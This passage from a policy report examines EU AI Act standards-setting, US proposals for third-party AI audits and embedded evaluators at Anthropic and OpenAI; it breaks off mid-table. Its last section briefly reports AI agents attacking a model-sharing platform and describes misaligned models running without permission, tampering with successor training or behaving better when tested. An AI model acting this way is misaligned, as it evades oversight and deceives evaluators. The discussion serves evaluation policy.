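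But a fixed number isn't obviously better. A ratio of 0.8 may be too lenient for one use and meaningless for another with few applicants, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. According to *Standardised bias?*, an academic commentary, the committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions by itself. But if it seeks consensus among groups with opposing interests, it may never find one, because experts don't yet agree on how to detect and reduce bias.

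Earlier harmonised standards covered matters like the flammability of toys. The academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observe that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. It found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 people.

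| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

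Corporate Europe Observatory's count is incomplete, missing at least 57 of the more than 200 experts the Commission said were involved. If the committee had exactly 200 members, corporations and consultancies could have held from 39 to 68 percent of the seats, depending on where the missing people worked. Consultants may well be easier to find online than civil servants, because they use LinkedIn to look for clients, though the group sees no reason to think that some members are more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online.

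JTC 21's own survey, which began in March 2025, appears to contradict the count. The European Commission says the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry still supplied most of the participants.

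The two results may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, industry's share would have fallen from 55 to 38 percent. Neither label identifies a consultant's clients. Consultants on the committee don't have to declare their clients publicly, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay some consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office.

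The national mirror committees matter more for the final vote, and a few of them publish lists of their members. Only two of the 89 people on the British committee came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members were from industry. In France, industry held more than half the places and civil society about 4 percent.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert, speaking anonymously, recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, but can influence it while the committee is still debating.

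Industry is also heavily represented in setting standards outside AI. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study that found industry and consultants made up half of ISO's participants, academics less than a tenth and nongovernmental organisations 3 percent.

### The case for so many industry seats

The Commission replies that writing a technical standard takes technical knowledge, and that the companies that have to follow it know whether it can work. It also argues that civil society has real influence on JTC 21. EU law guarantees a place for four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They cannot vote, but the one for small businesses, Small Business Standards, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every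 working group. Other groups take part, including the 5Rights Foundation, which also worked on the age-check standard.

The EU gives the four organisations a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI. That pays for staff and travel, but a single large technology company could easily match it. The Commission's evaluation found that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for the organisations to contribute. An expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

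A group with fewer seats can still have as much influence as a larger one. An officer in one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If so, one persistent consumer expert could change more of the text than a dozen company employees who rarely attend. A persistent company employee could do the same, and companies can more easily pay someone to do this full time.

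### What companies changed in the text

The best evidence comes from the work on Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert on both JTC 21 and the equivalent international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this requirement. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was JTC 21's editor for the work on quality management.

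Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and changing the rest. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, because its purpose and its definition of risk differed from the Act's.

The companies therefore did not get all the text they wanted. This suggests that outside experts and a public body with a veto can stop an unsuitable draft. But Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that big companies wanted such delays because they preferred to work at the international level, where they are even more dominant. This is speculation, and companies that needed a European standard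 also lost time.

Companies may have had more influence by writing first drafts, before the European work began. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies. The expert on both committees also said lobbying had often kept international AI standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money.

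A campaign group gathered most of this evidence through interviews, several of them anonymous. To test it, researchers would need each version of a draft, the comments on it, and the name and employer of each person who commented. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings should not reveal other participants' identities or employers.

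### Access to drafts and finished standards

Even the Commission says it doesn't know whom the members of JTC 21 work for, though the internal platform shows it their names and the national bodies that appointed them.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI, and much of the expertise with them. This is a good reason not to exclude people with conflicts, but a weaker reason not to name them. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

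The standards bodies have been more open about AI than they usually are. JTC 21 has a public website, and its chair published an overview of the planned standards in 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates a free newsletter on the work, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. These sources help outsiders follow the schedule, but they don't show who proposed which sentence in the standards.

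Standards bodies normally sell their standards, but a March 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made finished harmonised standards easier to obtain. In a case that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org brought against the Commission, the court held that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, and the Commission must release them to people who ask.

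The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It says a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal refers to it, so the public has no similar right to see drafts or minutes. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

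The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated November 25, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Citizens can currently request a standard once it has legal force, but by then it is too late to influence that edition.

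### The missed deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025. That February, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. According to the schedule in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging (keeping records of what an AI system does) should have gone to enquiry in February 2025. It went in May 2026, more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, was more than eight months late.

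CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but if a consumer group finds a loophole during the enquiry, the standard may be published without a fix. If the Commission accepts that edition, companies can rely on it until the next one replaces it.

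| Date | Standards | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 | |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards | |
| July 12, 2024 | | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow drafts to skip the formal vote | |
| November 19, 2025 | | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
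| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity go to enquiry | |
| July 12, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, on quality management | |
| July 27, 2026 | | The postponement takes effect |
| October 14, 2026 | The quality management standard gains legal force | |
| December 2, 2027 | | Most high-risk duties begin |
| August 2028 | | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

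The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. The standard appeared 38 months after the Commission's request, almost as long as the 39 months the AI Act took from proposal to publication. The drafters can fairly attribute part of that time to waiting for the law's final wording, but they still needed exactly two years after the Act's publication to cover one of the ten subjects in the original request.

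Private bodies have worked faster elsewhere. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and AIUC revises its standard for AI agents every quarter. But neither standard had to satisfy the AI Act, a set of national committees and a review by the Commission. When the EU asked for a standard that could carry legal force, ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, so the EU lost much of the time it might have saved by using it. Private standard-setting seems to be quick mainly when the drafters can decide what to cover.

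### The postponement

The late standards then helped delay the law's high-risk duties for standalone systems, such as hiring software, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards among the reasons for the change, along with national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

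Lawmakers passed this amendment in less than eight months, from the Commission's proposal to its adoption on July 8. Postponing duties is much easier than writing them, so this isn't a fair comparison with the standards committee's pace. But it does show that the EU's legislature can act fairly quickly when it agrees on what to do.

Lawmakers didn't have to wait for the late standards, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies could have complied without them. Small companies, however, would have struggled to work out what the Act required. Politics also influenced the decision. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that supporters presented the amendment as a way to reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU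 more time.

Late private standards can delay the public duties on high-risk AI, and a company that sells such AI saves money for every month of delay. If its employees also sit on JTC 21, which drafts the standards, the company has an incentive not to hurry. Nobody has shown that any member slowed the work for this reason.

Some of the Act already applies. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system began on August 2, 2026, as planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The rules for general-purpose models rely on a separate code of practice instead of JTC 21's standards.

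The new dates leave little room for delay. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to legal force, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the logging standard on May 30, 2027. If the Commission takes as long with that one, developers will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin.

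### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows these gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2023 that the Commission use common specifications for the safety and rights questions that technical standards don't address. Officials answerable to elected politicians would then decide, for example, how much discrimination is "acceptable" under Article 9. Companies could still lobby those officials but would no longer help write the text as committee members.

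The Commission would need enough expertise to write the rules, which takes more work than reviewing somebody else's draft. It would also have to consult the same companies about what is technically possible. If it announced its own version too early, members of JTC 21 might stop putting effort into theirs.

The Commission was worried about the delays, but in February 2026 it said it had no plan to write common specifications. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. In the meantime it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, but following guidance doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity.

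## Private verifiers and required audits in United States law and policy

The European Commission lets private bodies draft its AI standards but decides itself whether to accept them. Some American proposals would delegate more by letting private organisations, supervised by the government, judge whether AI systems are safe enough. California considered giving participating companies near-immunity from lawsuits, but the law it passed in September 2026 creates a voluntary scheme without that protection. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026.

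### A market in private regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a "regulatory market". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients did not achieve those outcomes.

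Suppose a state decided that AI agents may send no more than one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. One private regulator might require a person to approve large payments, while another might test each new version of an agent on thousands of forged invoices. The state could count the misdirected payments afterwards, so it wouldn't have to know in advance which method was better.

Much of the recent writing on this idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for it and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield gave the keynote at a Fathom workshop in February 2026. Fathom's account of the workshop, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, says that philanthropists fund the group and that it takes no corporate donations. But Fathom also sponsored California's bill and, according to a legislative analysis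 from April 2025, hoped to become one of the licensed bodies.

Fathom's version relies less on compulsion than Hadfield and Clark's. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom says participation should be mandatory where the danger is catastrophic, as with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. For ordinary harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system that encourages companies to join by offering them a market advantage, easier insurance and "legal clarity". The dispute in California was mostly about what legal clarity should mean.

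### What SB 813 first offered

Under state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which could certify AI models and applications for three years. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing AI systems, reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, and deciding when an updated model needed a new certificate.

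If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that this would protect companies that used a system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. A company might also avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could later show it had caused harm on purpose.

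Unlike Hadfield and Clark's design, the bill didn't require developers to hire a verifier or the state to set a measurable outcome. The attorney general would decide whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the applicant would develop the measurable standards, and the attorney general could not change the plan. The applicant would also audit its own independence from the AI industry.

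Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one. A coalition of child-safety and technology groups doubted that anyone except Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could meet the requirements. Fathom may well have been qualified, but it was asking for a law that would give it official powers and few competitors.

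The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, also opposed the bill, but on the grounds that it excluded industry from the new organisations. TechNet wanted the state to build on established standards bodies that its members can take part in, such as ISO.

### Whether verifiers would compete on quality or leniency

Supporters expect competition to improve the tests. Fathom says typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures may emerge only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. A verifier that learned to test long conversations could win business from rivals that test only short ones. A government agency with no competitors has less reason to invent a better test, and a statute that prescribes the old test may prevent the agency from switching.

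The Senate committee argued that verifiers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards, and the worst punishment in the bill was losing the designation. Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit rating agencies are real examples of this problem.

Both arguments can be right, depending on what a certificate is worth to the company that buys it. A developer gains from choosing the stricter of two verifiers when

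Pₛ − Pₗ > Cₛ − Cₗ

where Pₛ and Pₗ are what the strict and lenient certificates save the developer, and Cₛ and Cₗ are what it costs to earn them. Under the original SB 813, every certificate gave the same protection from lawsuits. The left side was therefore zero as far as lawsuits were concerned, and the cheaper certificate always won.

Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year. Meeting a strict verifier's requirements would cost $10 million, while meeting a lenient verifier's would cost $2 million.

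| Legal effect of a certificate (invented numbers, $ million) | Lawsuit costs avoided, strict | Lawsuit costs avoided, lenient | Net gain, strict | Net gain, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-immunity | 20 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Courts presume the developer was careful unless shown otherwise | 18 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| The audit is one piece of evidence | 14 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The developer prefers the strict verifier only in the last row, and that result depends on whether courts can tell a demanding audit from an easy one and give it more weight. Otherwise, the developer would again prefer the lenient verifier. Buyers and insurers could also reward strictness, but participants in Fathom's own workshop said industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak.

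Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise verifiers to prevent leniency. SB 813 let the attorney general revoke a verifier's designation if a system it certified caused significant harm. This could work for misdirected payments, which are common enough to count, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient verifier's clients a 3 percent chance. If the risks are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that neither group causes a disaster during a three-year designation, and the two verifiers' records would look the same to the attorney general.

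Fathom partly concedes this. It says a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally" than the mandatory one, and it leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several. So the case for a regulatory market is strongest for frequent, measurable harms, while much of the American debate is about catastrophes.

### What California enacted

McNerney dropped the near-immunity after the April 2025 hearing. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate under the next version created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to rebut it. The protection no longer covered companies that only used the system. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules, including disclosure of verifiers' donors and certification income.

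By January 2026, California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. A new state commission would designate the verifiers, now called IVOs. According to *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the IVOs would set the standards for each industry and then certify developers that asked. Each IVO would therefore have two of the roles that AIUC combines. TechNet now objected, correctly, that the scheme lacked clear incentives. The main incentive had been the protection from lawsuits, which was no longer on the list.

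The summer version separated those roles. A seven-member commission would publish the standards and IVOs would apply them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). AI companies would have had two of the seven seats. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

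Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much shorter bill on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no commission, certificate or presumption. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how to designate IVOs and when to suspend them. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and a company that hires one may pay market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

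In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when it opposed the bill and argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards and should remain free to find those standards inadequate. Read literally, the clause makes the existence of an audit relevant but doesn't mention its result, so its effect will depend largely on whether courts look at what the auditor found.

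The law also requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify the standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society groups appear only on a longer list of those the agency consults "as appropriate". Engineers from rival companies may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they share an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet.

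Under AB 1405, a companion law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, anyone selling audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own licensing board would investigate complaints about them.

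California will therefore register auditors before it requires many audits, and it may never require many. The Assembly committee noted repeated attempts to require them. Early versions of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and SB 243, its chatbot law, required independent audits, but the legislature removed those requirements before passing the bills. As of July 2026, the committee knew of no California law that required an independent AI audit.

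The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors. It cited a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and demanded auditors bound by professional standards. That demand is reasonable, but the Chamber and TechNet then opposed the version of SB 813 that would have had the state publish such standards, and said they preferred established standards bodies. Legislators who accept both objections will have to wait for those bodies to act, and the European Union's experience suggests that could take a long time.

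### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois instead required audits without setting up a market of licensed auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Skadden's alert *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, both large enough to need an audit, publicly supported the law.

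The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

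Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. From January 1, 2028, it must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The final text, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, requires the auditor to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the following year.

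Illinois requires developers to give auditors more access than New York City required for its bias audits of hiring software. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. These precautions make sense for material that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

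The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the methods used and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy. The law doesn't require the developer to hand over the full report, although its rules on public records recognize that the state might obtain it.

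The audit's main limit is that it need only check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Suppose the framework says the developer will add safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer sets that threshold very high. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran its tests, compared the scores with the threshold and did what the framework prescribed. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to test the model or decide whether the threshold is too high. Fathom calls this kind of check a "transparency audit" and compares real evaluation to an independent crash test. Fathom is promoting its own proposal, but the wording of the Illinois law supports its distinction.

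Compliance audits can still be useful because companies may break their own safety promises under commercial pressure, and an outside auditor with access to internal records can discover that. The law also requires developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, which customers would never see.

A bad finding has no automatic consequence. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the company may worry more about the published report than the fine.

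MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state adopted it. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to train auditors.

Other states are still experimenting. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and private experts verify them. Virginia ordered a study of licensing, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, so it is not an independent source on them.

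### The federal draft and the White House accord

The American text closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal is the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline those that broke them. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

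These IVOs would examine the models as well as the paperwork, Fathom says. If an IVO found an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer. Congress had not passed any of the major frontier AI bills by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own designs. Anthropic's would let the government block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, and would pool funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. According to Fathom, OpenAI's would have developers hire their own auditors and give the government an advisory role. Fathom considers it the weakest of the three on independence. Pooled funding would address the same incentive as Gujarat's central payments did, but a company that proposes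 rules for its own inspection has an interest in all the other details.

Current federal policy is a set of promises that companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Under the accord, internal teams deal with the problems, and an independent committee of the board oversees the response.

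The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies meet the December 31 deadline, they will have auditors 93 days after signing the accord and a year before Illinois requires one.

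This is good evidence that voluntary arrangements can start sooner than law. But the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to define the minimum controls. An auditor can begin by learning how the company works, but can't report on compliance until the standard exists. A company could also favour an auditor whose expectations match the controls it already has.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

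Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. She argues that the accord's largest gap is that it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work.

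Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whose rivals would otherwise undercut them. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Sullivan says people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", so accreditors should watch the auditors.

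Both firms would benefit from such rules. Schellman is already accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and was the first auditor AIUC approved. Desai praises the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review as a promising step, and it could bring work to firms like hers. If the government required accreditation, new competitors would have to spend time and money to get it.

Their description of the problem doesn't depend on their motives. Shea Brown, who runs the smaller assurance firm BABL AI, also says clients can't tell which auditors are legitimate, and would build accreditation first. Brown sells audits too, but the SOC 2 market independently supports the worry about undercutting.

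The proposed remedy has weaker support. Gujarat's certified auditors showed that qualifications do little to restrain a competent auditor who wants next year's contract, and Desai's recommendations let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Independent review of assessors' work could do the most of any of the recommendations, particularly if the reviewer retests the system instead of only reading the file.

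Qualification rules could also exclude people with relevant expertise. The specialists who know how frontier models fail often work at research groups that have never sought accreditation, while an accredited firm may have worked mainly on passwords and backups. Desai acknowledges that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A rule could therefore require a team with both kinds of expertise, which would benefit accredited firms less than requiring accreditation would.

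Nobody has settled who pays if an approved system later causes harm. Fathom says open-ended liability discourages people from becoming assessors. But an assessor with no liability risks only its reputation and perhaps its licence. A law could make assessors liable for negligent work up to a fixed amount and require them to insure against that liability, which would give insurers a reason to check how carefully assessors test.

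### How the designs compare

| | SB 813 as introduced (2025) | SB 813 as enacted (2026) | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | No | No | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | No, but six companies agreed |
| Who chooses the assessor? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Developer, whatever the result | Probably the developer | Developer |
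| Who qualifies? | Bodies the attorney general designates | Bodies a state agency designates, under criteria due by 2028 | Anyone with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | Bodies a federal centre licenses | Not defined |
| What is published? | Aggregate information in annual reports | No audit results required | Summary and redacted report | Aggregate findings | Unclear |
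| What follows a bad finding? | No certificate, so no protection from lawsuits | No penalty, though a court may consider the audit | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Referral to attorneys general, who can go to court | The company's board committee oversees a response |

The developer chooses its assessor in every column of the table. Licensing narrows the choice, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed firm. No legislature has adopted the random assignment of auditors that Gujarat used, although a state could try it with as few as four or five licensed frontier auditors.

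The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. These three risks provide another way to compare the designs.

The original SB 813 fails to protect injured people. They would have lost the right to compensation because of a private body's mistake, while that body would have lost at most its designation. The enacted version avoids this because a court can disregard a poor audit. Which harms the enacted version covers won't be known until the state agency writes the criteria.

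Illinois and the federal draft concentrate on catastrophes, so their audits do not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Legislatures can address those harms in other laws, and an audit that tried to cover every harm might examine them all poorly. The federal draft is stronger than Illinois on the ways that AI causes harm because its verifiers would test the models. Those tests may still disappoint, because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses, it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

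How well the accord does on all three counts will depend on the minimum standards and on whom the companies hire. The public can judge it only if the companies publish what the auditors examined and found. Illinois will require that from 2028, and a company that wanted credit for its promise could start publishing this with the first audit under the accord.

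## Outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies

Before the White House set its December deadline for hiring outside auditors, two of the six companies had agreed to let evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced narrower pilots with METR and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators can see much more than someone who tests a finished product, but they need the company's permission to see it.

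### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models.

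Companies also use models internally before they release them. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might run without permission inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and on how staff respond to warnings. Evaluators can't learn either of these by testing the model alone. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

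When Apollo published this argument for embedded evaluators, it hoped to become one. But an outsider can't examine a company's internal monitoring without access to it.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants METR to understand Anthropic's systems nearly as well as Anthropic's own staff do.

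Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article that quotes the announcement. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions, only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

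METR says it is funded by donors and hasn't accepted money from AI companies. But it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models for evaluations and other research. A company could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing this computing, without cancelling a contract.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots that were narrower than Altman's promise. The table compares these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

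| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with internal tools, whom staff may approach freely | Anthropic can redact material in set categories |
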